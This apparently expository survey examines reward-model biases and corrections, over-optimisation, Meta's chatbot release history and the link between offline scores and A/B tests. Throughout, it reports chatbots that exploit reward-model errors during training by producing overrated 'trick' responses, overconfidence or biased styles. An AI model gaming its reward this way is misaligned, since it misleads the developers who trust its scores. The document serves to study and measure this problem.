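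Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An older model could not tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several recent models were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

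All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with such an admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. This could distort a win rate if, for example, a chatbot version had learned from another model's text and its predecessor hadn't.

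### Corrections

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with extra training data. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the response annotators had rejected. They then trained the reward models to prefer the response annotators had chosen over this modified one.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points respectively. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeable responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. With only 100 pairs per feature, the increases could also be due to chance.

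Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Before it computes a score, a reward model represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average $h$ over padded answers and over concise ones, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$, which they scale to length one. They then remove the part of every $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

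This method narrowed the length gap without lowering accuracy on the unpadded answers, and it also reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. It did little to reduce sycophancy or the preference for particular models' styles, which probably don't lie along any single direction.

As a more drastic correction, Nie and colleagues at Meta deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, then trained the chatbot against those scores. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

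They attribute the rise to the conversations in the training prompts, because a chatbot tends to copy the style of earlier turns. They therefore filtered overused phrases out of the reinforcement-learning prompts as well as the fine-tuning data. The filter, which also repaired formatting, reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live traffic.

Copying explains why a chatbot uses emojis, but it's less clear why the chatbot would use more of them as training goes on, since it was already copying before. Perhaps the reward model gives higher scores to warm, excited replies, and this chatbot's warm replies tend to contain emojis. Training would then increase both warmth and emoji use, even though the reward model's input contains no emojis. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a second training run with emojis removed from the prompts too.

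When emojis are hidden from the reward model, it gives a reply the same score with six emojis as with none. The win rate therefore can't reflect a change that users would notice at once.

### When a correction moves the bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, followed a correction through to the trained chatbot. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that included a penalty for length:

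$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They ran the training four times for each of three penalty values, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened responses as intended. It also made the chatbot express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

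To see how a length penalty can affect confidence, start with the ideal result of training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and a smaller $\beta$ means that training pursues the reward more strongly. Suppose length and confidence in the starting chatbot's responses, each measured in standard deviations, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5. If the reward subtracts one point per standard deviation of length and ignores confidence, training changes average length by $-1/\beta$ and average confidence by $+0.5/\beta$. Confidence rises because the shorter responses that training favours contain fewer caveats.

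Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of prompts and responses can reliably detect when a correction has moved a bias to another feature. A correction that removes the bias, one that moves it and one that makes responses worse can all produce the same accuracy and win rate on that set, even if the researchers know the true quality of every response in it. The two corrections above kept their scores on standard reward-model benchmarks, but these are also fixed sets, so the scores cannot reliably show whether the bias moved. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to confirm that the bias had been removed rather than moved. They recommend optimising at least two different chatbots against the corrected reward model, then measuring correctness and the drift in length, confidence and sycophancy.

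This proof only partly applies to a win rate between two chatbot versions, because the new version writes its own responses. But if the reward model that guided the training is also the judge, it may reward the overconfidence that the training produced. Human judges could do better on the same responses if they checked the facts.

Training also depends on the scale of the scores, not just their order. Doubling every score doesn't change how many prompts each chatbot wins, but it has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce different chatbots.

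### Training until the reward stops working

Over-optimisation is hard to study with human judges because researchers need reliable judgements at many stages of training. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and scored its responses with both models. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

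An invented example shows how this affects win rates. Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of response: plain ones 90% of the time, good ones 9.9% and trick ones 0.1%. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Their true values are 0, 1 and −2, so the reward model is wrong only about the trick responses. The table applies the formula for $\pi^*$ and compares the trained chatbot with the original, counting ties as half a win.

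| Training strength | Share of trick responses | Reward-model win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.6% | 57% | 56% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 3% | 68% | 65% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 32% | 92% | 60% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 59% | 97% | 38% |

The reward-model win rate is nearly right at first and becomes badly wrong only once the trick is common, when its error grows quickly. An accuracy test on the original chatbot's responses would almost entirely miss this problem, because only 0.2% of random pairs include a trick response.

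The gold-model design is limited because the gold model is perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree with each other and change their minds. Because the gold model's scores define what counts as good, the experiment also can't show what happens when the people who supply the labels are wrong.

Lee, Samson and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a similar test on advertising text in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*. They trained two ranking models on separate sets of past experiments in which real people had seen competing adverts. A language model wrote several versions of an advert, the first ranking model ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write better ones. The second ranking model only scored the results. The table gives the average gain in score over the initial versions, with the implied win rate in brackets.

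| Round of rewriting | Gain according to the guiding model | Gain according to the separate model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 (58%) | 0.355 (59%) |
| 2 | 0.330 (58%) | 0.221 (56%) |
| 3 | 0.277 (57%) | 0.160 (54%) |

The first round produced a gain according to both models. In the second, the guiding model's score rose slightly while the separate model's fell by more than a third. A team with only the guiding model would have had no reason to stop after one round, as Lee and colleagues did in their live campaigns. The rewriting changed prompts rather than the language model's parameters, and adverts are much shorter than conversations, so over-optimisation may begin earlier or later in chatbot training. The table also has no confidence intervals.

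### Pairwise rewards and ensembles

Some researchers propose training on comparisons to avoid over-optimisation. Their argument starts from a problem with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Lamparth and colleagues used and Meta later adopted. The chatbot writes several responses to each prompt, and standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 therefore have the same effect as scores of 1, 3 and 5, so trivial differences can influence training as much as large ones.

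The Pref-GRPO paper, which introduces a method for training image generators, claims that pairwise rewards help. A judge compares the responses in a group in pairs, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others. But this doesn't automatically remove the problem. If the judge ranks the three responses in the same order, their win rates are 0%, 50% and 100%, which have the same effect after GRPO's adjustment.

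Win rates limit the effect of a single extreme score. With scores of 3, 3.5, 4 and 20, the adjustment puts the first three responses close together, while win rates keep all four evenly spaced. Otherwise, the benefit depends on the pairwise judge making better decisions, and the flip rates that Tripathi and colleagues measured give reason to doubt that it does when the judge is a prompted model. Success with images is also weak evidence that win rates would help in chat.

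Another common defence is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response and the developer averages the scores. If $k$ models have errors of equal variance and every two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging multiplies the error variance by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

With a correlation of 0.6 between models, averaging five of them reduces the variance by 32%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 40%. A developer can also distrust responses on which the models disagree, but this won't catch responses that all of them overrate. Fein and colleagues note that ensembles regularise scores in general but can't remove a chosen bias. For example, the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested all learned from the same data, and on average they disagreed with people about most of the vague responses, so averaging their scores would probably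 not have helped much.

### A second judge trained on the same labels

Meta's pairwise reward model was also used to evaluate a chatbot trained on pointwise scores. The more often the two models make the same errors, the less this second evaluation protected against over-optimisation.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they are wrong on only 16% of the pairs where they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are wrong on 26% of those pairs, which is only slightly better than one judge alone.

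Meta's two judges shared their labels as well as their starting model, so their errors are probably correlated. If annotators slightly favoured jargon or confident answers, or if a few hundred careless labels happened to favour emojis, both models could learn the same bias. The pairwise model could still catch errors from scoring a response on its own or from chance differences between two training runs. Disagreement between the judges is therefore a useful warning, but they can easily share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that a chatbot has improved.

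Lee and colleagues' second model gave better protection because it learned from different experiments. It could detect rewrites that exploited chance patterns in the first model's data, but not a bias present in all the experiments, such as people's tendency to click on misleading headlines. A chatbot developer who splits one pool of annotators' comparisons in two to train two judges faces the same limit. The second judge can catch the annotators' shared biases only if it learns from other people's choices, and starting it from a different base model helps.

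## Meta's fifteen chatbot versions and the release where the win rates split

In November 2024, Meta's reward models rated version 12 of its character chatbot the biggest improvement of any release when evaluated on user traffic, but users engaged no more than before. Nie and colleagues report win rates and A/B results for eight consecutive releases, so version 12 can be compared with seven others that had better A/B results.

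### The release cycle

Meta's team produced fifteen versions between March 2024 and March 2025, one every 27 days on average. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

Each cycle began with new conversations, in which annotators compared responses. The team added these comparisons to all the earlier ones and retrained the reward models. They then trained the next chatbot, starting from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B model. For each prompt, one of several candidate chatbots generated a batch of responses, and the team trained the new chatbot to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. Some candidates had 405 billion parameters and were too slow for the live product, but they could still supply examples. A short round of direct preference optimisation then addressed urgent problems with safety and style. The final step was reinforcement learning on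 conversations cut off partway, in which the reward model scored only the next reply.

The reward model therefore influenced each version twice, by choosing examples and by scoring replies, before the team used it to calculate a win rate. Keeping evaluation conversations separate from training ones prevents a chatbot from scoring well by memorising prompts, but a reward model that overrates a certain kind of reply will overrate it on new prompts too.

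A version that passed the offline checks went into a seven-day A/B test against the version in production. Nie and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the lifts in breadth and depth with Fieller's theorem, a standard method for ratios of noisy averages. They treated each user's result for the whole week as one observation, so someone who chatted every day didn't count as seven independent observations.

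### Win rates before launch

Until the launch, annotators compared each version with its predecessor and with GPT-4o, and the pointwise reward model compared each version with its predecessor on internal traffic.

| Version | Reward model, against predecessor | People, against predecessor | People, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 50.2% | 39.6% |
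| 5 | 57.6% | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| 6 | 56.2% | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 46.2% |

The reward model gave a higher win rate than people did all six times, by 5 points on average. Symmetric errors would have pulled its win rates towards 50% instead. At 71% accuracy, such errors would have turned a human win rate of 51.3% into a reward-model win rate of about 50.5%.

The comparisons with GPT-4o show that the small gains in the human win rates add up to roughly the right amount of progress, while the reward model's win rates greatly exaggerate it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply from one release to the next. Version 2 had a 38.5% win rate against GPT-4o, and multiplying its odds by those of the next five human win rates predicts 44.7% for version 7, close to the 46.2% that annotators gave it. The reward model's win rates for the same five releases predict 71%.

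Some of the exaggeration may come from training each version against the reward model's own scores, and some from counting prompts won or from judging fixed prompts instead of live conversations.

Nie and colleagues take both win rates staying above 50% as confirmation of steady progress, and the results against GPT-4o support them on the direction of change. However, the size of the reward model's win rate was not informative about the size of the human win rate, with a correlation of about −0.04 across the six versions. Six points in such a narrow range can't rule out a real relationship, but they show no sign of one.

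The team also ran small A/B tests on versions 2, 3 and 4. Depth increased by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%, while the reward model's win rate rose from 53.6% to 57.4%. The intervals are too wide to conclude that the increases in depth really shrank, and the interval for version 4 includes zero.

### Eight public releases

After the launch, the team could also calculate win rates on user traffic. The pairwise model's figures begin with version 12.

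| Version | Pointwise, internal | Pointwise, user | Pairwise, user | Breadth lift, % (95% interval) | Depth lift, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aug 2024) | 49.7% | 52.2% | – | −0.38 (−1.70 to 0.95) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 (Sep) | 59.4% | 53.6% | – | 1.73 (0.71 to 2.76) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 (Sep) | 65.8% | 63.7% | – | 2.09 (0.94 to 3.25) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 (Oct) | 63.7% | 66.5% | – | 4.47 (3.47 to 5.48) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
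| **12 (Nov)** | **43.7%** | **70.7%** | **66.8%** | **0.05 (−0.40 to 0.48)** | **−2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2)** |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | 57.3% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 2.12 (1.56 to 2.68) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 (Feb) | 57.3% | 68.1% | 64.0% | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 (Mar) | 50.3% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 0.41 (−0.12 to 0.94) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Breadth and depth each clearly rose in five releases, though not the same five. Version 12 was the only release with a statistically significant drop in either measure.

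Version 12's breadth result rules out a gain of even half a percent. The loss in depth is less certain because its interval only narrowly excludes zero, and with sixteen lifts in the table, one might do so by chance. The evidence that version 12 brought no improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Since breadth was flat, an influx of casual users probably doesn't explain the lower depth.

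The pairwise model was not useful for detecting the problem with version 12. Both models rated it above versions 13, 14 and 15, all of which did better with users. Version 12's pairwise win rate was 3.9 points below its pointwise one, but this is not evidence of partial detection, because the difference was larger for version 14 (4.1 points), which had the largest gain in breadth of any version, and for version 15 (6.6 points).

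The warning sign was version 12's win rate on internal traffic, which was 43.7%, the lowest of any version and 20 points below version 11's. Its user win rate was 27 points higher than its internal one. In the other seven releases, the two rates differed by at most 11 points.

### What a reading of 70.7% allows

Meta's pointwise models were about 71% accurate on unanimous pairs from user traffic. If that accuracy held for version 12's responses, its measured win rate of 70.7% could be wrong by up to 29 points, and the true win rate could have been anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. A measured rate of 70.7% guarantees a majority only if the reward model judges at least 79.3% of the pairs correctly, and Nie and colleagues report no accuracy that high.

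With symmetric errors and 71% accuracy, the reading would mean that people preferred version 12 on 99% of pairs, which is not credible for consecutive versions of the same chatbot. Either the errors favoured version 12 or the way of counting inflated its lead. Counting alone could inflate the lead substantially. If the true score gaps between the two versions' replies followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a flawless reward model would report a win rate of about 70.7%, while individual annotators would choose the new version only about 56% of the time.

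The same calculation for version 14's 68.1% implies that people preferred it on 93% of pairs. That is hardly more believable, yet version 14 was a success. An implausibly high result is a good reason not to treat a reward-model win rate as a human win rate, but it doesn't show that a release is bad.

### Two prompt sets or two reward models

Nie and colleagues don't make it entirely clear what "internal" and "user" refer to. Their text describes win rates *on* internal traffic and *on* user traffic, which suggests that one reward model judged two sets of prompts, but a figure caption describes reward models *trained* on internal traffic and on user traffic.

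The rest of the evidence favours reading the labels as referring to prompts. The table of versions also splits false refusals, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request, into internal and user, and there the labels name the prompts the team used to measure the refusals. But the caption may still be right, because Nie and colleagues' discussion of version 12 also refers to two reward signals.

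The explanation for version 12 depends on whether one reward model scored both prompt sets or each set had its own. If there was one model, it scored version 12's replies as better on one kind of conversation and worse on the other. A reply style that this model overrates everywhere would have raised both win rates, so version 12 must have changed in a way specific to user conversations, or else become worse on internal ones for some additional reason. If there were two models, a simpler explanation is that the chatbot learned a style that one model overrated and the other, trained on different comparisons, did not. The model for internal traffic would then have served as a second check, much like the separately trained model in Meta's advertising experiment.

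### Why version 12 might have failed

Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation. They say that reinforcement learning pushed version 12 towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and that the chatbot overfitted to the user traffic used to train the reward model.

Overfitting to user traffic can't fully explain version 12's results, because the people in the A/B test were users. A chatbot overfitted to users' conversations should have done badly with Meta's testers and well in the A/B test. Training on recent user prompts isn't harmful in itself. A separate A/B test compared two models trained from the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. For over-optimisation to explain the flat engagement, the reward model must have been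 wrong about version 12's replies to users as well.

Training the chatbot can itself make a reward model wrong in this way. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses over-optimisation as distribution shift, in which training moves the chatbot's responses away from the ones that the reward model learned to compare. Even with unlimited comparisons of the earlier responses, the standard method may miss the best chatbot. The paper corrects for the shift by giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the current chatbot is likely to write.

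Meta's cycle also addresses this problem, though more slowly, by adding new comparisons every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated such a cycle with a 410-million-parameter chatbot and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the annotator. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the trained reward models came closer to the gold one, but some remained after four rounds in every design tested. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and restarting from the original chatbot was the most robust way to begin each round. Meta pooled its comparisons and seems to have restarted each time, yet it still had a bad release in its twelfth round. The simulation was easier than Meta's task because the gold model stayed the same and the instructions always came from the same dataset.

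### Reward models on later conversations

Nie and colleagues measured how quickly Meta's reward models went out of date. They tested each pointwise model on the most recent batch it had trained on and on batches that annotators labelled later. Each batch came from either static chat (finished conversations) or interactive chat (live ones).

| Last training batch | Static, same batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, same batch | Interactive, next batch |
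|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

On the next batch of interactive chats, two of the three models did no better than chance, and the third did only slightly better. Nie and colleagues attribute this to how changeable live conversation is.

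Nie and colleagues also point out that accuracy on all the data up to December rose with each retraining, from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chat and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive chat. They take this as evidence that the reward models were accumulating knowledge of preferences. But each retraining also added one of the test batches to the training data, which would raise overall accuracy even if the model learned nothing that applied to future batches. They acknowledge that training on later batches hardly improved accuracy on earlier ones. Perhaps the model mostly learned from each batch how that month's annotators judged that month's chatbots.

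A reward model that is near chance on new conversations makes a failure like version 12 possible in every cycle, but that weakness doesn't by itself explain why the win rates split in this one. A model that guessed at random would give a win rate near 50% on any set of prompts. To give 70.7% on one set and 43.7% on another, version 12's reward model must have had systematic preferences, even if they had little to do with what annotators wanted. Version 11's reward model also had this weakness, yet version 11 was one of the most successful releases. It came out a week after the October batch, so its reward model was trained on that batch or on September's, and both of those models did badly on the next batch.

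### Other candidates

Meta's testers and its users also wanted different things from the chatbot. Staff and outside experts used mildly adversarial conversations to test whether a character would follow its instructions, while most users presumably just wanted to chat. A livelier but less obedient version might please users and annoy testers, and the win rates from an accurate reward model would then split.

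Version 12 shows small signs of this. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 85.9% to 83.7%, and its share of cooperative responses on internal prompts fell from 90.5% to 87.9%. But version 13 was no more cooperative and still had an internal win rate of 57.3%. A real difference in tastes also doesn't explain why users engaged no more than before if the change supposedly pleased them. The A/B test can't rule out that they preferred the individual replies but didn't want to chat for longer or more often.

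Another possible cause is the reward used to train version 12. Nie and colleagues cite the failure of "the V12 experiment" as one reason they no longer use their models of user behaviour as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, which suggests that version 12 was trained on them. If so, version 12 differed from the other releases in its training reward, which had its own biases, and not just in how hard the team optimised it. The behaviour models also agreed closely with the preference reward model, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. They seem to have rated version 12 highly as well, although real users' behaviour didn't improve.

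Nie and colleagues also write that emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and that they reduced it afterwards by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. Their table of versions doesn't show the spike. It gives the share of responses with an emoji as 20.2% for version 10, 15.9% for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12, all below version 1's 27.8%, and has no figures for later versions. The text and the table may be based on different prompts or different ways of counting, but the table's figures don't support emojis as the cause of the split in win rates.

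### Telling the causes apart

The data make three explanations unlikely. Random reward-model errors would not have produced the split, sampling error is far too small to explain it, and a chatbot that had simply become better at pleasing users should have raised engagement. The two main remaining possibilities on user traffic are that the reward models overrated version 12's replies or that people preferred those replies but didn't change how much they used the product.

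Human comparisons between versions 11 and 12 would have largely settled this. If annotators had preferred version 12 about half the time on user prompts, the reward models were wrong. If they had preferred it two-thirds of the time, preference and engagement had diverged. The same comparison on internal prompts would have shown whether version 12 had become worse there. But Meta's record of human win rates stops at version 7, just before its win rates on user traffic begin.

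A cheaper test uses a second reward model trained on different comparisons. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* used separate preference models for training and testing in 2022. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) trained two preference models on separate parts of a dataset, used the first to pick high-scoring responses, and scored those responses with the second. On the SHP dataset, the two models' scores diverged once the first had about four responses to choose from. On HH-RLHF, they diverged only when it had many more. In Meta's case, a widening gap would have pointed to errors particular to its first model, though not to biases that both models shared.

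### Testing the 65% rule

After version 12, Nie and colleagues adopted a rule to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. They write that successful versions had typically had win rates between 50% and 65%, and that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and restored the gains in engagement.

Three releases exceeded 65% on the pointwise user win rate, which the paper cites when it introduces the rule. Version 12 failed, but versions 11 and 14, at 66.5% and 68.1%, had the two largest gains in breadth of the eight releases. The three releases above the limit raised breadth by 4.4% on average, and the five below it by 1.2%. Version 14 came after the team adopted the rule, so the claim that versions 13 to 15 complied isn't true on this measure. If the limit applied to internal traffic too, it would have excluded version 10, another success.

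The rule does fit the pairwise win rates, which were 66.8% for version 12 and 64.0% for version 14. Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues mention keeping win rates below 70%, which fits the pointwise win rates. But each cut-off has to fall within a gap of less than 3 points between one failure and one success. With 1,000 independent prompts for each version, the difference between two win rates would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

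There is a theoretical case for some limit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction once, at a point the paper calls the hacking threshold. If the true reward rises at first and then falls, a developer should stop at the peak. The theorem doesn't locate that peak, and it gives no reason to think that different reward models and chatbots would all reach it at a win rate of 65%.

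The meaning of a fixed limit also depends on the reward model's accuracy. Suppose people prefer the new version on 65% of pairs. If the reward model's errors are symmetric, the measured win rate is 53% at 60% accuracy and 57.5% at 75% accuracy. The second win rate is closer to the limit only because the reward model is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warns against directly comparing scores from different preference models, and win rates from reward models of different accuracy aren't strictly comparable either. Meta kept retraining its reward models and updating its evaluation prompts, so the 66.5% for version 11 and the 70.7% for version 12 may not be on quite the same scale.

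The 65% limit might still work as a signal to stop training. Versions 12 and 11 might each have done better if the team had stopped earlier. Testing this would require at least two checkpoints from the same training run, one below the limit and one above it, in the same A/B test.

Nie and colleagues' other precaution, watching for a large difference between the user and internal win rates, fits the record much better. Any threshold between 11 and 27 points would have stopped version 12 and let the other seven through, including the two that raised breadth most. The rule still rests on a single failure, but it doesn't depend on a cut-off within the margin of error.

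### Win rates and engagement across the releases

Nie and colleagues don't report how closely the win rates tracked engagement, but the correlations are easy to calculate from their table.

| Pointwise win rate | Correlation with breadth lift | Correlation with depth lift |
|---|---|---|
| User traffic, all eight releases | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| User traffic, without version 12 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Internal traffic, all eight releases | 0.48 | 0.50 |
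| Internal traffic, without version 12 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

These figures come from very few data points. The correlation of 0.50 between the user win rate and breadth has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Without version 12, the correlation rises to 0.85, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.98. This suggests the user win rate was a useful guide most of the time. But version 12 was the failure that developers most needed the win rate to predict, and a developer deciding on a release doesn't know in advance which version to exclude.

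The internal win rate did surprisingly well at the simpler task of separating releases with a clear gain in breadth from those without one. The three without, versions 8, 12 and 15, had the three lowest internal win rates, all under 51%. The other five had internal win rates of at least 57%. If internal win rate and gains in breadth were unrelated, the chance of such a clean separation would be 1 in 56. But this pattern was found by looking through the results afterwards, so it would need to hold for new releases before anyone relied on it.

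New features also complicate the comparison. Version 9 let users request images, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth over text-only versions, which is nearly all of version 9's lift. In version 10, the chatbot began to add images without being asked, and they call this the main driver of that release's 2.1% gain. Better text may have contributed little to either result. Leaving out both releases hardly changes the correlation between the user win rate and breadth, which becomes 0.52, but it leaves only six releases as evidence.

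## Field tests of whether offline scores predict A/B results

Meta's eight public releases are too few to show how well an offline score predicts an A/B test. In 27 experiments on another Meta assistant, the offline score seldom got the direction of the A/B result wrong when the two models had similar capability. When their capability differed, the score could be wrong almost every time, until Li and colleagues corrected for the difference.

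### How Meta built the score

Li and colleagues compared offline predictions with A/B results in 489 contrasts, each between a candidate and the control in the same experiment. The candidates ranged from training checkpoints to rewritten system prompts. The offline score comes from their classifier, which predicts whether a user will return within six hours, not from a preference model. Like a pointwise reward model, the classifier scores one reply at a time.

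They argue that a score like this can predict an experiment's result only if three conditions hold. First, the behaviour that the classifier predicts has to stand for what the experiment measures, which here is engagement over seven days. A user may return within six hours because the answer was useful or because it was not. Second, the classifier, which learned from older versions' replies, has to score a new candidate's replies correctly. Third, the test conversations, and the way the developer averages and rescales the scores, have to preserve the differences that appear among real users.

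The order matters because rescaling can't fix a classifier that predicts the wrong thing. A reward-model win rate depends on the same three links, with an annotator's choice as the label, and Meta's version 12 could have failed at any of them. Li and colleagues tested only the end of the chain, so their results don't show that each of the first two links holds.

The suite contains 4,832 past conversations, each cut off at one user message. An LLM judge read each whole conversation and chose the message where a strong and a weak assistant would differ most. It gave low ratings to greetings and high ratings to messages that called for planning or repairing a misunderstanding. Each candidate answers the same 4,832 messages, and the classifier scores the answers. The raw score is the candidate's average minus the control's.

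A calibrated composite then turns the raw score into a prediction by taking a weighted sum of four features, including the raw score and a label for whether the candidate's capability tier is above, below or the same as the control's. Li and colleagues do not disclose the weights, though their supplement mentions formatting density and output length as features. They fitted the weights on older experiments and froze them before the later ones began.

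### Counting right and wrong calls

The offline prediction and the A/B result each come with an interval. If the whole offline interval lies on one side of zero, it counts as a call. The call is correct if the A/B interval lies entirely on the same side, and goes in the wrong direction if the A/B interval lies entirely on the other. A call is unconfirmed if the A/B interval includes zero. A miss is a clear change in the A/B test that the offline score didn't call. With $C$ correct calls out of $P$ calls, and $O$ clear changes online, the summary figure is

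$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{P+O}$$

which reaches 100% only if the score calls every clear change correctly and makes no other calls. The last 113 contrasts, from eight experiments, gave these results:

| | Raw classifier score | Calibrated composite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong-direction calls | 31 | 0 |
| Unconfirmed calls | 17 | 17 |
| Clear changes missed | 13 | 10 |
| **F1** | **34.3%** | **81.1%** |

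Some of the unconfirmed calls may reflect real effects too small for the A/B test to detect. On an earlier set of contrasts, precision (the share of calls that were correct) was 82.9%, and it rose to 94.0% when Li and colleagues gave partial credit for A/B intervals that lay mostly on the predicted side.

Treating some scores as inconclusive also prevented many errors. Requiring a prediction from the raw score for every earlier contrast raised the number of wrong-direction predictions from 8 to 18. Developers who report win rates could likewise treat a range around 50% as inconclusive.

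### Why the raw score collapsed

The raw score's F1 had been 75.8% on the earlier 286 contrasts. Almost all of the fall to 34.3% came from contrasts between models of different tiers.

| Contrasts | Same tier, raw | Same tier, composite | Different tiers, raw | Different tiers, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier 286 | 71.8% | 72.8% | 82.6% | 98.6% |
| Next 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Last 113 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 3.0% | 97.1% |

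(The two zeros for same-tier contrasts in the middle row mean little, because only one of those 68 contrasts showed a clear change online.)

Contrasts between tiers made up a similar share of each set (26% of the earlier set, 24% of the middle set and 31% of the last), but the kind of contrast changed. In all 22 contrasts between tiers in the middle set, the classifier rated the candidate far above the control, by a wider margin than in at least 90% of the earlier contrasts between tiers, yet users engaged less with the candidate.

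The problem was already visible in the older data. Among the eight earlier contrasts with the highest raw scores between tiers, the raw score yielded seven calls, of which six pointed the wrong way and none was correct. As with version 12, the highest offline scores were misleading. Li and colleagues describe the collapse as a shift towards a known failure, but they don't explain why the classifier overrated those candidates.

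The tier label alone determined the direction in all 22 cases. On the middle set, the composite reached an F1 of 97.8% without the classifier and 77.2% with it, because the classifier added only unconfirmed calls. A developer should not need 4,832 conversations to learn which of two models belongs to the higher tier. The classifier was more useful on an older set of 84 contrasts, where the tier label alone reached 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9%, and the two together 77.7%.

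Same-tier contrasts are the relevant ones for choosing between checkpoints or system prompts, and they made up 78 of the last 113 contrasts. Of the composite's 42 directional predictions on them, 25 were correct, 17 were unconfirmed and none were in the wrong direction. It missed 8 clear changes. Its F1 was 66.7%, compared with at most 59% for a rule that always predicts the same direction. Its 3.7-point lead over the raw score could easily be due to chance.

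Many of these contrasts also share a control group, so they're far from independent. When Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, the composite's same-tier F1 ranged from 5% to 89%. Even if the contrasts were independent, getting the direction right in all 25 resolved calls would be compatible with a true error rate of about 11%.

### Rival scores, including two win rates

Li and colleagues also tested five other evaluators that Meta's teams were already using, on 157 contrasts from seven experiments. The calibrated score reached an F1 of 72.4% and the raw classifier reached 55.0%. The other five, labelled A to E, reached 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0%.

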